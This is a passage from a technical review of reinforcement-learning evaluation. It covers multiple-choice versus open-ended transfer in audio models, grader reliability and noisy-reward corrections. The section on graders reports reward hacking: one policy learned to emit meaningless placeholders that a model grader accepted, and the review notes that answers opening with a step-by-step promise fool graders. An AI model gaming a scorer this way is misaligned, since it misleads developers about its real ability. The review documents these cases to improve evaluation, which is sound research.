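The option-free questions are harder. Before training, Qwen2-Audio-7B got 45.2% of MMAU right with options and 27.1% without. A one-point gain may not mean the same thing in both formats, so it's worth dividing each gain by the starting model's error rate in that format.

With options, the starting model got 54.8% of questions wrong, and GRPO's gain of 14.8 points removed 27% of those errors. Without options, the starting model got 72.9% wrong, and GRPO's gain of 2.3 points removed about 3% of the errors. The ratio of the second share to the first is 0.12, slightly below the transfer ratio of 0.16. For R1-AQA, the shares are 43% and −1%, so the ratio is −0.02 or −0.03, depending on rounding.

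The two measures agree here, but they diverge when the starting model is near the ceiling in one format and far from it in the other. For example, a hypothetical policy might rise from 90% to 95% with options and from 40% to 50% without. The transfer ratio is 2, as if the training had worked twice as well on open questions. Yet the training removed half of the errors with options and only a sixth of those without, a ratio of 0.33. Reporting only one measure can therefore make the same result look like a success or a failure.

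Guessing can't explain the missing points either, since it would make the multiple-choice gain smaller. If a model guesses whenever it doesn't know the answer, as the correction by Raman and colleagues assumes, it had already guessed some of its newly known answers correctly before training. With four options, 2.3 points of new knowledge would then raise its score by only about 1.7 points. GRPO raised it by 14.8, so roughly 13 points need another explanation.

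### What survives in silence

Part of the explanation is that the gain had little to do with sound. When Chen and colleagues replaced the MMAU recordings with silence but kept the options, the GRPO policy still beat its starting model by 11.2 points. AudioMCQ's training used questions chosen because they seemed to require the audio, but the model gained more with silence (6.4 points) than with the recordings (5.0).

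Subtracting the gain in silence from the gain with real audio gives a rough estimate of the gain that depends on hearing. Averaged over all eight of the team's own combinations of model and method, the gain in silence on MMAU was 6.9 points with options and 0.1 without, while the part that depended on hearing was 1.4 points in both cases. So nearly all the MMAU gain lost when the options were removed had not depended on the recording. On MMAR, however, the part that depended on hearing shrank from about 1.5 points to 0.5. All of these differences are small enough for noise to matter, but they suggest that the little listening the policies learned may carry over to questions without options better than the headline ratios imply.

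The team also trained policies entirely on silence, then tested them with real recordings and options. GRPO on Qwen2-Audio-7B gained 7.6 points on MMAU, about half of what it gained from training with sound. On MMAR it gained 2.1 points, compared with 7.2 from training with sound. RFT gained more on MMAU from silent training (5.3 points) than from training with sound (3.0). Silence can't teach a policy to process sound, so these gains must come from text, from the options or from learning how to answer. But the other half of GRPO's MMAU gain required audio during training, which suggests that the sound mattered.

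### Answers that were not on the list

Some of the gain lost when the options are removed came from learning to follow instructions. Qwen2-Audio-7B answered outside the option list on 17.2% of MMAU questions before training and 7.6% after GRPO. Its rate of picking a wrong option from the list fell less, from 37.6% to 32.4%.

When the starting model picked an answer from the list, it was right 54.6% of the time. If the 9.6% of answers that moved onto the list were right equally often, that alone would have added about 5 points. The remaining 10 or so have to come from choosing better among the options, and accuracy on answers that were on the list did rise, from 54.6% to 64.9%. By this rough calculation, following the format explains perhaps a third of the gain.

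Learning to pick an answer from the list explains almost none of the gain for the models built on Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, because that model already did so on 99.6% of MMAU questions. The three models built on it still gained four or five points with options, but two of them lost the whole gain when the options were removed.

Answers counted as outside the list could also be correct answers that the checking program failed to read. Lyu found this problem with programs that look only for a typeset box. In Lyu's tests, 26.6% of the starting models' readable outputs contained a box, compared with 58.3% of the trained models' outputs. Chen and colleagues' program also searches the running text for an option, so it should catch most such cases. Checking the stored answers with a second program, as Lyu did, would show how many it missed.

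### Which corrections hold up

Averages can hide what happens to individual questions, so Chen and colleagues took the questions that the starting model got wrong and the trained policy got right, and tested those again in silence and without options. They left out cases in which the starting model became right under one of the new conditions. For GRPO on Qwen2-Audio-7B, 122 corrected MMAU questions remained:

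| In silence | Without options | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | 7 | 6% |
| Right | Right | 5 | 4% |
| Right | Wrong | 48 | 39% |
| Wrong | Wrong | 62 | 51% |

Only the top row contains the corrections a designer would hope for, those that depend on the sound but not on the answer options. No method produced more than seven of these on either benchmark.

On 48 questions, the gain from training remained when the recording was silent but disappeared when the answer options were removed. One of these questions asks about ten seconds of whistling and lists four nursery rhymes. The starting model picked "London Bridge Is Falling Down", while the trained policy correctly picked "Mary Had a Little Lamb", even when the recording was silent. Without the list, the policy answered "Twinkle, Twinkle, Little Star". The team then asked the question in six open phrasings. The policy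 gave that answer to all four that mentioned a nursery rhyme or children's song, with or without sound, but never to the other two.

The bottom row is harder to interpret. Chen and colleagues call these corrections "option-bound audio", meaning that the recording only helped the policy choose among the listed answers. They could also reflect partial hearing. A policy that learns to recognise a plucked string can pick "bass guitar" from a list whose other entries are a flute, a drum and a trumpet. Asked openly, it might answer "a string instrument", which the grader is instructed to reject because it is broader than the reference. That policy has learned something about sound, but not enough to name the instrument. Silence may also have just pushed the policy towards a different guess. The sorting can't distinguish these explanations, and the corrections in this row make up half of the total.

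### Training without the options

The policies were trained on questions with answer options and then tested without them. Perhaps they had learned to use the audio, but the unfamiliar format hurt their performance. To check, Chen and colleagues repeated the training without options.

The reward had to change because there was no longer an option to match. An exact-match reward would have given zero to "The child is in a quiet indoor room" when the reference was "Quiet indoor room", and if all eight answers in a group had scored zero this way, the policy would have learned nothing from them. The new reward therefore accepted any response that contained the reference answer as whole words, so "female" did not count as a match for "male".

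After training on open questions, GRPO on Qwen2-Audio-7B gained 2.0 points (± 1.4 across seeds) on open MMAU questions, compared with 2.3 after training with options. VCRL gained 3.0 points after open training, compared with 2.1 with options. On Qwen2.5-Omni-3B, GRPO gained 1.9 points after open training, compared with 1.2 with options. Training in the test's format made little difference, which rules out the format mismatch as the main reason for the low gains.

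But the low transfer ratio doesn't mean that training with options wasted an opportunity, because training without them did not do clearly better on open questions. The policy trained with options gained about as much open-ended skill as this recipe could teach by either route, plus about 12 points that appeared only when the options were present. The danger is that a developer could read the 14.8-point gain as a measure of what the model can now do.

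This control rewards any response that contains the right words, including one that lists several candidates, such as "a piano, a violin or a bass guitar". If the policy shifted towards answers like that, a stricter reward might have produced a larger gain from open-ended training.

### How far the finding reaches

The models have only three to seven billion parameters. Larger ones might behave differently, as Lyu's one larger pair did on answer style, though that pair was also trained differently. Nobody has run the audio experiment on a frontier model.

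Training was also short. GRPO used four questions per update, so 200 updates covered about 800 questions, less than a tenth of the training set. More training might eventually teach a policy to use the audio, but the published models are evidence against this. R1-AQA and Audio-Reasoner gained far more than the team's own policies with options and no more without them, so whatever their developers did differently added only gains that depend on the options.

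An unreliable grader could also make open-ended gains look smaller by rejecting correct free responses. But to shrink a true gain of 14.8 points to 2.3, it would have to reject about 84% of the newly correct answers, which is implausible for a model comparing short phrases with a reference.

Audio may be an unusually bad case. *A Survey of Audio Reasoning in Multimodal Foundation Models* (2026) describes earlier work which found that models could solve many MMAU questions from the text alone, and that training on text alone could raise accuracy on audio questions. When the text is enough to find the answer, rewarding the right letter does not favour listening to the recording over relying on the text. This would be less of a problem with a benchmark whose questions required the recording.

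The closest comparison is with image models. Liu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Multiple Choice*, rewrote 20,000 multiple-choice questions about images as open questions and used them to train Qwen2.5-VL models with GRPO. The trained models were as accurate on multiple-choice benchmarks as models trained on multiple-choice questions, and they improved by about six points on open questions. Scores on existing benchmarks were up to 20 points higher with options than without. So options inflate scores for images too, but training without them helped the image models and barely helped in the audio study. Better rewards may explain some of the difference, because *Beyond Multiple Choice* sorted questions by answer type and rewrote and checked each type differently, whereas the audio team applied one set of rewriting rules and one matching rule to every question. The image models may also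 have had more relevant ability for training to bring out.

Finally, the audio reward was an answer key, so the experiment tests the policies and not a learned scorer.

### Learning to write by choosing between responses

Other researchers have trained models to answer with a letter and seen the models' open-ended writing improve. In VMR-RLVR, for example, Zhang, Ding and colleagues trained a policy to pick the better of two responses by letter. They took about 20,000 pairs from existing preference data, randomized the order of the two responses, and dropped pairs that were too easy for the model.

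To keep the responses from becoming very short, the team also had a reward model score the policy's own free responses to 5% of another set of about 20,000 prompts, or roughly 1,000, and gave this part of the objective a weight of 0.1. The comparison policy learned from the same reward model on all of those prompts, with no letters. Scores are averages over seven benchmarks:

| Starting model | Before training | Reward model alone | Letters plus some reward model |
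|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 32.66 | 37.47 | 40.76 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 28.95 | 28.99 | 31.29 |
| Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct | 35.39 | 37.92 | 38.42 |

The benchmarks are MT-Bench, AlpacaEval 2.0 and WildBench for general conversation, two tests of creative writing, and two of following instructions (IFEval and a LiveBench version of it). The average mixes scales, with MT-Bench scored out of ten and others out of a hundred. AlpacaEval and one creative-writing test account for almost three-quarters of the first model's 3.29-point advantage. Both are graded by a language model, and such scores can reflect style more than substance. Zhang, Ding and colleagues checked that their policy's responses were about as long as the comparison policy's, so a bias toward longer responses is unlikely to explain the advantage.

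IFEval is better evidence because a program can check whether a response followed its instructions, such as a word limit. The 14-billion-parameter model rose from 72.58 to 76.71 on it and the Llama model from 61.00 to 70.79, and both scores were higher than after training with the reward model alone. Some of what the policies learned therefore did carry over to the responses they write themselves.

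It is less clear whether the gain came from the letters. *Where and What to Reward?* (2026) varied the training prompts and the type of reward separately, and found that gains on open-ended tasks require a reward model. With a verifier as the scorer, gains plateaued no matter how open the prompts were. This suggests that the small amount of reward-model training produced the gain in VMR-RLVR. However, full reward-model training did worse than a small amount combined with the letters, which suggests the letters helped. But full training also gives a policy more chance to exploit the reward model's mistakes, so a small amount might do better even without the letters.

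A policy trained on the same 1,000 prompts at the same weight, but with no letter questions, would distinguish between the two explanations. The closest test in the study was direct preference optimization, which uses the preference pairs to train the model directly to make preferred responses more likely. That policy averaged 33.77, far below 40.76, so the information in the pairs wasn't enough by itself. But that policy also had no reward-model training, so the main question remains open.

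Zhang, Ding and colleagues say that in preliminary runs, rewarding only the answer letter substantially improved reasoning on open-ended tasks. In a less encouraging example from their paper, a policy trained this way compares two recipes for herb tea, argues that the first is better, repeats this in its conclusion, and then puts B in the answer box. The prompt gives conflicting instructions about how to label the answers, so the example is weak evidence of anything general, but it is a reminder that the reward depended only on the letter.

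### Mixing lettered and open questions

Large training mixtures often contain both multiple-choice and open questions. Akter, Prabhumoye and colleagues (2025), in *Nemotron-CrossThink*, assembled about 589,000 questions in mathematics, science, law and other subjects, split roughly evenly between the two formats. They trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO and a reward that required both a correct answer and the right layout. They dropped open questions with reference answers longer than ten words so that the remaining answers could be checked by rule.

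One experiment kept the same training mixture but removed the options from its multiple-choice questions. Average accuracy over seven benchmarks rose from 55.66% to 56.87%. It rose by 2.3 points on the two mathematics benchmarks, which ask for free responses, and by 0.78 points on the five general benchmarks, which are mostly multiple-choice. Training without options therefore did not reduce average accuracy on the mostly multiple-choice benchmarks.

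Akter and colleagues think the policy improved because it could no longer earn reward by guessing. That's plausible, but the gain is small and they didn't measure guessing. In a related comparison, a mixture weighted towards open questions beat one weighted towards multiple choice by only 0.6 points, and that lead depended on two small benchmarks. On one of them, the AMC23 mathematics set, each problem is worth 2.5 points, and the two mixtures differed by a single problem. On two of the larger benchmarks, the mixture with more multiple choice scored higher.

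The same study shows how much the questions themselves matter. Training on one source at a time, the team used two that were entirely multiple choice:

| Training questions | MMLU (%) | MMLU-Pro (%) | MATH-500, free response (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74.20 | 45.00 | 48.30 |
| MMLU training set | 69.76 | 38.50 | 22.00 |
| Synthetic multiple choice | 70.45 | 52.41 | 54.20 |

Training on MMLU's own questions cut accuracy on free-response mathematics by more than half, while training on synthetic questions in the same format raised it by almost six points. The format alone can't have caused both changes. The MMLU run also lowered accuracy on MMLU, so there was no gain to transfer. Dividing the loss on mathematics by the loss on MMLU would give a "transfer ratio" of 5.9, but that ratio is meaningful only when training has produced a clear gain in the training format.

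The reward also depended on exact wording. If the correct answer was "(A) Sky is blue", a policy that chose A but worded the rest differently earned nothing. Asking for only the letter raised the average by 1.2 points. Developers who remove the options have to handle such differences in wording on every question.

### Why the results differ

The lettered options in these studies differ in kind. An audio question offers short labels, and a policy can often choose one from the wording alone. In VMR-RLVR, each option is a complete piece of writing of the kind the policy must later produce. Deciding which of two essays is better requires some sense of what makes an essay good, which could plausibly help the policy write one.

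Unlike the audio policies trained with options, the policies in VMR-RLVR and *Nemotron-CrossThink* also earned rewards for free responses during training. That direct practice may have contributed to any improvement in these two studies, so neither cleanly tests whether a reward for letters transfers by itself.

Gains may also depend on what the model could already do. Naming an instrument from a recording requires a perceptual ability that a small audio model may lack, and a few hundred updates are unlikely to supply it. Writing a clearer answer or finishing a calculation may only require the model to apply existing abilities more reliably. Even training with random rewards has raised a Qwen model's mathematics scores, so a rise on MATH-500 after multiple-choice training doesn't necessarily mean the trained model learned mathematics from the options.

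The studies also measure different things. Chen and colleagues tested the same policy on the same questions in two formats and compared the gains, while Zhang, Ding and colleagues compared finished policies with one another on open-ended tasks. Both findings can be true, because a policy could lose most of its multiple-choice gain when the options are removed and still write better answers than a policy trained another way. A developer choosing between training recipes needs to compare the resulting policies on open-ended tasks, while one who has only a multiple-choice score needs the comparison between formats to estimate how much of that score users will see.

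## Grading free responses without creating a false result

To compare a policy's gains with and without answer options, a researcher has to grade every free response. These grades are harder to trust than a letter check because nobody can list every acceptable wording in advance. If the grader is too strict, a policy that learned the subject looks as if it learned only to use the options. If the grader accepts more wrong answers after training than before, the test shows a false gain.

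### How much the options give away

Keeping the options would avoid these problems, but the options contain clues to the answer. *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (Chandak, Goel and colleagues, 2025) measured those clues by fine-tuning a small model, Qwen3-4B, to pick the right option without seeing the question. The model was right on 41% of held-out MMLU-Pro questions, where guessing would give 10%, and on 39% of questions from the older MMLU, where guessing would give 25%. On MMMU-Pro, a ten-option benchmark of questions about images, it reached 51% without seeing the image or the question.

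Some clues are easy to spot. One MMLU-Pro question asks for a change in entropy, and nine of its ten options end in "J/K". The correct option is 0, with no unit. Clues can also remain after a benchmark has been cleaned. GoldenSwag is a corrected subset of HellaSwag, an older benchmark that models could often answer without the question. The fine-tuned model scored 93% on GoldenSwag, higher than its 87% on HellaSwag.

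These figures show that the clues exist, but an ordinary model may not use them all. Without fine-tuning, the same Qwen model got only 23% on MMLU-Pro from the options alone. However, like the fine-tuned model, a policy trained on thousands of lettered questions has a chance to learn the clues.

### Questions that need their options

Some questions, such as "Which of these planets has rings?", have a single right answer only when the options are shown. A researcher has to find these questions and drop or rewrite them before collecting any responses.

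Chandak and colleagues dropped questions that were unsuitable without their answer options. A language model rated MMLU-Pro's 12,000 questions from 1 to 10 on whether they made sense without options, and about 5,500 scored at least 8. The team took 800 of these, balanced across subjects, and two of the researchers independently judged whether each was specific enough and had a single correct answer. Only 493 passed, so using the model's filter alone would have left a set in which about 38% of the questions were unsuitable. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 very difficult science questions, 126 passed.

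Dropping questions changes the mix of subjects on the test. In MMLU-Pro, the number of law, psychology and history questions fell considerably, while questions with numerical answers were more likely to remain. The multiple-choice score should therefore be calculated from the same remaining questions. Otherwise, a difference in scores could come from the change in subjects as well as the change in format.

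Rewriting keeps more of the questions. In *Improving Data and Reward Design for Scientific Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Chen, Lin and colleagues (2026) used OpenAI's GPT-4o to convert all of GPQA-Diamond. GPT-4o first sorted the questions by whether they had one right answer or many. One question gives the lifetimes of two quantum states and asks which energy difference would let an observer tell them apart. The correct option is $10^{-4}$ electronvolts, but any value well above $10^{-7}$ would do. For questions like this, GPT-4o extracted the condition that a right answer must meet, used it as the reference and checked that the original correct option met it. It then rewrote each question in open form.

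GPT-4o scored 22.4% on the rewritten set, down from 50.0% with options, and OpenAI's o1-mini fell from 60.0% to 25.8%. The best models that Chandak and colleagues tested dropped more than 20 points but still reached about 60% on the 126 questions that human annotators approved. The comparison is loose because the two studies tested different sets of models. But the annotators rejected 72 of the same 198 questions, so some of the steeper fall on the rewritten set may come from questions that stayed ambiguous after rewriting.

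### Collecting the answer

A response often contains several paragraphs of reasoning, and the grader has to find the answer in it. *Right Answer, Wrong Score* (Molfese, Moroni et al., 2025) tested how well programs do this. Four people read 1,000 responses from eight small models to multiple-choice questions and recorded the final choice in each. The study then compared these records with the results of two automatic methods, a search for text patterns such as "The answer is" and xFinder, a language model trained to extract answers.

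When the prompt required a fixed answer format, the patterns agreed with the human readers at a Cohen's kappa of 0.98 (kappa measures agreement beyond chance, and 1 is perfect). Agreement fell to 0.91 when the models could write freely and to 0.84 when they reasoned step by step. For the better version of xFinder, agreement fell from 0.98 with the fixed format to 0.90 with step-by-step reasoning. The human readers still agreed with one another at 0.97.

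This was enough to change the conclusion about whether step-by-step reasoning helped on one benchmark. The patterns gave the models an average accuracy of 57.7% with the fixed format and 57.6% with step-by-step reasoning, while xFinder gave 58.0% and 60.3%. These questions still had options, which makes the intended answer easier to recognise.

Researchers can avoid much of this by asking for the final answer in a marked place and grading only that. Chandak and colleagues asked for the answer between tags, while Su and colleagues gave their grader only the last line of the response. Either choice also stops a policy from scattering candidate answers through its reasoning to get a match.

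### Comparing it with a reference

The question about the planet with the shortest day shows how each common method can go wrong:

| Method | What it compares | Example of an error |
|---|---|---|
| String matching | The exact text with the reference | Rejects "the planet Jupiter" |
| Word-boundary containment | Whether the reference appears as whole words | Accepts "Saturn, not Jupiter" |
| Answer matching | Meaning, with a language model that has the question and the reference | Accepts "Jupiter or Saturn" if its instructions tolerate extra answers |
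| Reference-free judge | Nothing; a language model decides whether the response is right | Accepts "Saturn" after a convincing explanation |

String matching errs mostly by rejecting correct answers. In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025) cite an analysis of mathematics training data in which over 38% of the responses a rule-based checker marked wrong were correct.

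Containment accepts more wordings, but Su and colleagues found that it made a poor training reward on exam questions from many subjects. Accuracy fell from 26.2% for policies trained on 20,000 questions to 16.9% for those trained on 100,000. With a learned scorer that compared each answer with the reference, accuracy rose from 30.8% to 35.0% over the same range. The team did not establish why containment did worse with more data. They also tried rewarding word overlap, the number of shared words divided by the number of distinct words in both texts. If the reference is "Jupiter", the answer "the planet Jupiter" earns a third of the full reward. In most comparisons, policies trained with word overlap did worse than those trained with containment.

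In answer matching, a language model judges whether the response means the same as the reference in the context of the question. Chandak and colleagues' instructions require the response to contain at least as much information as the reference. The response can be more specific, such as "Labrador" where the reference is "dog", and numbers must agree within 1%. The instructions also allow additional correct answers. This is sensible for an honest attempt, but a matcher told not to assess correctness may accept a response that lists several candidates.

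A matcher doesn't need to be able to solve the question, whereas a reference-free judge more or less does. But sometimes checking an answer directly is easier than matching it to a reference. If the task is to draw a graph that contains a cycle, many graphs are correct, and checking for a cycle is easy, while deciding whether two large graphs have the same structure can be very hard. Matching is also unsuitable for summaries, translations and most code, which have no single reference meaning.

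### How well each method agrees with a trusted grade

Chandak and colleagues first compared the methods on the hardest level of MATH, a set of competition problems, because a rule-based program can check its answers reliably. They graded responses from Qwen2.5-7B and measured agreement with the program by Scott's $\pi$:

$$\pi = \frac{P_o - P_e}{1 - P_e}$$

Here $P_o$ is the share of responses on which two graders agree, and $P_e$ is the share expected by chance, given how often they mark responses correct. Correcting for chance matters because a useless grader can have high raw agreement. If a model is right 70% of the time, a grader that accepts everything agrees with the truth on 70% of responses, yet its $\pi$ is −0.18.

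| Method on MATH | Scott's $\pi$ |
|---|---|
| Picking the option to which the model gives the highest probability | 0.07 |
| Ordinary multiple choice | 0.26 |
| Judging each option separately as true or false | 0.43 |
| Reference-free judge, DeepSeek-V3 (671 billion parameters) | 0.72 |
| Answer matching, Qwen3 (1.7 billion parameters) | 0.97 |
| Answer matching, DeepSeek-V3 | 0.98 |

Giving DeepSeek-V3 the reference answer raised its agreement from 0.72 to 0.98, and a model hundreds of times smaller did almost as well with the reference. The true-or-false method put the tested model's accuracy at about 50%, close to the figure of about 52% from answer matching, but it often gave the model credit for the wrong questions. Researchers comparing only the averages would have missed this and thought the method accurate.

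No program could check free responses to MMLU-Pro and GPQA-Diamond, so the two researchers graded about 800 on each benchmark. The responses came from GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3, Llama 4 Maverick and Qwen3-32B. The researchers used web searches and calculators, and kept only the questions that had passed their screening. On both benchmarks, recent large matchers agreed with a human grader about as well as the two humans agreed with each other, and the small Qwen3-4B came close. Reference-free judges did worse, and multiple choice did worse still. More than 80% of the errors by the strongest judges, DeepSeek-V3 and OpenAI's o4-mini, came from accepting wrong answers.

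The comparison slightly favours matchers, because the human graders were also matching responses to the reference. If a reference is wrong, the human and the matcher will make the same mistake, while a judge that detects the error will appear unreliable. The study is good evidence that a model can replace a person in comparing answers with a key, but not that the key is right.

Su and colleagues depend on their answer key in the same way. They compared verdicts from Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct and GPT-4o and found a kappa above 0.87 on college questions from many subjects and above 0.85 on school mathematics. Taking a majority vote over several Qwen verdicts made little difference. Two models can agree because they share a mistake, so the team also had people check 500 responses and reported strong agreement with both models. But the graders had references written by experts for examinations, so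 these results don't establish that graders would agree as well if the references came from a web forum or another model.

The choice of method can also change which model ranks highest. Chandak and colleagues ranked 17 models by multiple choice and by answer matching. On the screened MMLU-Pro questions, R1-Distill Llama 70B and Gemma-3 27B fell considerably in the rankings when they had to write their own answers. On GPQA-Diamond, WizardLM 2 and Llama 4 Scout fell, while models tuned for conversation, such as GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku, tended to rise. Replacing one matcher with another caused no statistically significant changes. Screening the questions made more difference. Llama 4 Maverick and Qwen3-32B fell sharply on the full MMLU-Pro but not on the screened questions.

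Answer matching was no more expensive than multiple choice in most of these tests. Models wrote longer responses when they had options, often because they solved the problem first and then went through the list. The extra text cost more than running the matcher. However, Chandak and colleagues did not test models trained to exploit the matcher.

### How a grader can produce a gain

Even a good grader makes some mistakes, and their effect on a score is easy to calculate. Let $p$ be the policy's true accuracy, TPR (true positive rate) the share of right answers that the grader accepts, and FPR (false positive rate) the share of wrong answers that it accepts. Then

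$$\text{observed accuracy} = \text{TPR}\cdot p + \text{FPR}\cdot(1-p)$$

and solving for $p$ gives

$$p = \frac{\text{observed accuracy} - \text{FPR}}{\text{TPR} - \text{FPR}}$$

If TPR and FPR stay constant, the observed gain is the true gain multiplied by TPR − FPR, the same factor by which random scorer errors weaken a reward. With a TPR of 0.95 and an FPR of 0.05, a true gain of 10 points appears as 9. If the letter check makes no mistakes, the transfer ratio is also 10% too low, which rarely changes a conclusion.

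Changing rates are much more dangerous. Suppose a policy is right 30% of the time both before and after training, and the TPR stays at 0.95, but the FPR rises from 0.05 to 0.20. For 1,000 responses:

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted | 285 | 285 |
| Wrong answers accepted | 35 | 140 |
| Observed accuracy | 32% | 42.5% |
| Share of accepted answers that are right | 89% | 67% |

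The score rises by 10.5 points although the policy has learned nothing. With the new FPR, the formula gives the true accuracy after training, $(0.425 - 0.20)/(0.95 - 0.20) = 0.30$. With the old FPR it gives 41.7%, so a researcher who measured the grader's errors carefully, but only before training, would report a corrected gain of almost 12 points.

Grader errors can also hide a real gain. If true accuracy rises from 30% to 40% while the TPR falls from 0.95 to 0.70, perhaps because the policy now words its answers unusually, the measured score falls from 32% to 31%.

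Training can change these rates even if the grader stays the same, because it changes the answers being graded. Cai and colleagues cite tests in which model graders, including GPT-4o, accepted between 35% and 66.8% of wrong answers that began with a promise to solve the problem step by step. A policy that learns to open its answers this way raises the FPR without solving more problems.

### When training finds the grader's mistakes

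Chen, Lin and colleagues saw a policy exploit a grader that had the reference answers. They trained the policy on about 100,000 open-ended science questions, using a language model to compare each final answer with the reference. In an early run, this grader accepted meaningless placeholders such as `$ANSWER`. For a question about crustacean larvae, the extracted answer was only the placeholder, but the grader's written check attributed a complete sentence about dispersal and feeding to the policy. The policy soon produced almost nothing but placeholders, and training collapsed in less than one pass through the data.

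The team told the grader to check that an answer was complete and meaningful, but the grader still made serious mistakes. For example, it accepted a response that gave only one of the four medical conditions in the reference and rejected another for leaving out minor details. In the main comparison, training with this kind of reward lowered accuracy on GPQA-Diamond from 47.5% to 42.7% and on its open version from 16.3% to 9.8%. The rewards were high, so using their average to measure accuracy would have made the training look successful.

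A test therefore needs an audit grader that is separate from the scorer and never used in training. Otherwise, a policy that has learned to exploit the scorer will exploit the test as well. The audio study kept the two separate, but Su and colleagues did not fully do so. They used Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct to score responses in some runs, to produce the training labels for the smaller scorer in others, and to grade the final test.

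With one of the training algorithms, accuracy on the exam questions was 3.7 points higher with the smaller scorer than with rule-based rewards. The lead was 1.0 point on five mathematics benchmarks and 2.3 points on three general ones. Part of the advantage is probably real, but a separate grader on the exam questions would show how much.

Even when the audit grader is a different model, people need to check a sample of its verdicts, because models can share weaknesses and a policy may inherit a judge's consistent errors. The sample should include both accepted and rejected answers from the policy before and after training. In the worked example, checking 100 accepted answers each time would find about 89 right before training and 67 after, a drop that is too large to be chance and that checking only the earlier answers would miss.

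The same sample provides a direct estimate of true accuracy. After training, the grader accepted 42.5% of answers, of which 67% were right, and rejected 57.5%, of which about 2.6% were right. Weighting the two rates by these shares gives an estimated true accuracy of 30%. With 100 accepted and 100 rejected answers checked at each point, the estimated gain has a standard error of about 2.6 points. That is precise enough to detect a false gain of 10 points, but confirming a real gain of two or three points requires a much larger sample.

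### Training with a scorer known to be wrong

Cai and colleagues tested two ways to use the same error rates to correct the reward during training. One, backward correction, applies the formula for $p$ to each reward. If the scorer accepts 10% of wrong answers and rejects 20% of right ones, an accepted answer gets a reward of $(1 - 0.1)/0.7$, or about 1.29, and a rejected one gets about −0.14. The average reward is then 1 for right answers and 0 for wrong ones.

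GRPO rescales rewards within each group, which would completely undo this correction if it were applied to the rewards directly. The team had to insert the corrected values after the rescaling.

Forward correction needs only the share of right answers that the scorer rejects, here 0.2. It gives accepted answers a weight of 0.2 and rejected ones −0.8. Right answers then have an average weight of zero, since $0.8 \times 0.2 - 0.2 \times 0.8 = 0$, while wrong answers average −0.7. The policy therefore learns by moving away from wrong answers, and its expected update points in the same direction as it would with a perfect scorer.

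To estimate how often a rule-based checker rejected right answers, the team sent a random sample of its rejections to a small language model for a second opinion. The table shows average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks, in per cent:

| Starting model | Before training | Rule-based reward | Language-model judge | Rule plus second opinion | Second opinion plus forward correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
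| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 20.3 | 31.6 | 27.0 | 30.1 | 33.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 45.2 | 50.8 | 49.6 | 51.2 | 53.2 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 12.6 | 15.9 | 8.7 | 14.1 | 17.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 25.2 | 41.1 | 29.6 | 39.3 | 43.1 |

Forward correction beat the plain rule by 1.4 to 2.4 points. Simply adding the small model's second opinion to the reward did worse than the rule for three of the four models, possibly because the small model also accepted some wrong answers. A language-model judge alone did worse than the rule every time and left the Llama model less accurate than before training.

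In a further experiment, the scorer's errors depended on the answer's format, as they might when a scorer is given a new kind of answer. The scorer rejected 5% of right answers in a standard layout but 45% of those in riskier forms, such as decimals or answers without a box. It accepted 20% of wrong answers regardless of format. Uncorrected training lowered the smallest Qwen model's accuracy from 20.3% to 17.6%, while forward correction raised it to 31.9%. This result is encouraging, but it comes from one small model with artificial errors.

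Both corrections assume that the scorer continues to accept right answers more often than wrong ones. This assumption fails when the policy writes only placeholders and the scorer accepts them. The policy then gives no right answers, and an FPR close to 1 leaves almost no difference between the rewards for right and wrong answers, so a correction has no useful signal to recover.

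## Testing the scorer itself on new output formats

Before training a policy on free responses, a developer can test the scorer on free-response answers of known quality. The result depends heavily on who wrote the answers and which ones the test compares.

### Pairs, best-of-N and AUROC

Most tests of reward models pair a better and a worse response to the same question, and the scorer gets a point for giving the better response the higher score. Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, give half a point for a tie, so a scorer that gives every response the same score gets 50%, the expected result of random guessing.

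In a best-of-N test, a policy writes N answers to each question, the scorer picks the one it scores highest, and the result is how often that pick is right. This is harder than comparing pairs because one overrated wrong answer is enough to make the pick wrong. Suppose one of eight answers is right and the scorer has a 90% chance of ranking it above each of the seven wrong ones. If those seven comparisons were independent, the scorer would pick the right answer only 48% of the time.

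Best-of-N results can also be too close together to distinguish the scorers. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (Gadetsky, Kodryan and colleagues, 2026) compared ten process reward models, which score each step of a solution, on eight answers per question from a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model. The reward models' picks averaged between 60.0% and 60.8% accuracy over three benchmarks. At least one of the eight answers was right 69.1% of the time, so a perfect scorer would have reached that accuracy, and all ten models missed most of the possible gain.

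AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. It usually pools answers to different questions. Here are five answers with invented scores:

| Question | Answer | Correct? | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which planet has the shortest day? | Jupiter | Yes | 0.9 |
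| Which planet has the shortest day? | Saturn | No | 0.8 |
| Which planet has the shortest day? | Earth | No | 0.7 |
| Which planet is closest to the Sun? | Mercury | Yes | 0.4 |
| Which planet is closest to the Sun? | Venus | No | 0.3 |

Two right answers and three wrong ones make six pairs. Jupiter scores higher than all three wrong answers, but Mercury scores higher only than Venus, so the AUROC is 4/6, or 0.67. The scorer ranks the answers within each question perfectly, but it gets only one of the three pairs right when the answers come from different questions. No single cut-off separates the right answers from the wrong ones, since any cut-off low enough to accept Mercury also accepts Saturn and Earth.

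Whether this matters depends on how the developer uses the scores. GRPO compares answers to the same question, so this scorer would still push the policy towards the correct ones. But it would be a bad choice for measuring accuracy or for selecting training examples by a fixed minimum score.

The opposite failure is more dangerous for GRPO. Suppose a policy answers easy questions correctly 80% of the time and an equal number of hard questions correctly 20% of the time. A scorer that gives 1 to every answer on an easy question and 0 to every answer on a hard one has an AUROC of 0.80, although the score doesn't depend on the answer at all. Under GRPO, all the answers in a group would get the same reward, so the policy would learn nothing. A developer therefore needs to measure the scorer's accuracy within questions as well as its pooled AUROC.

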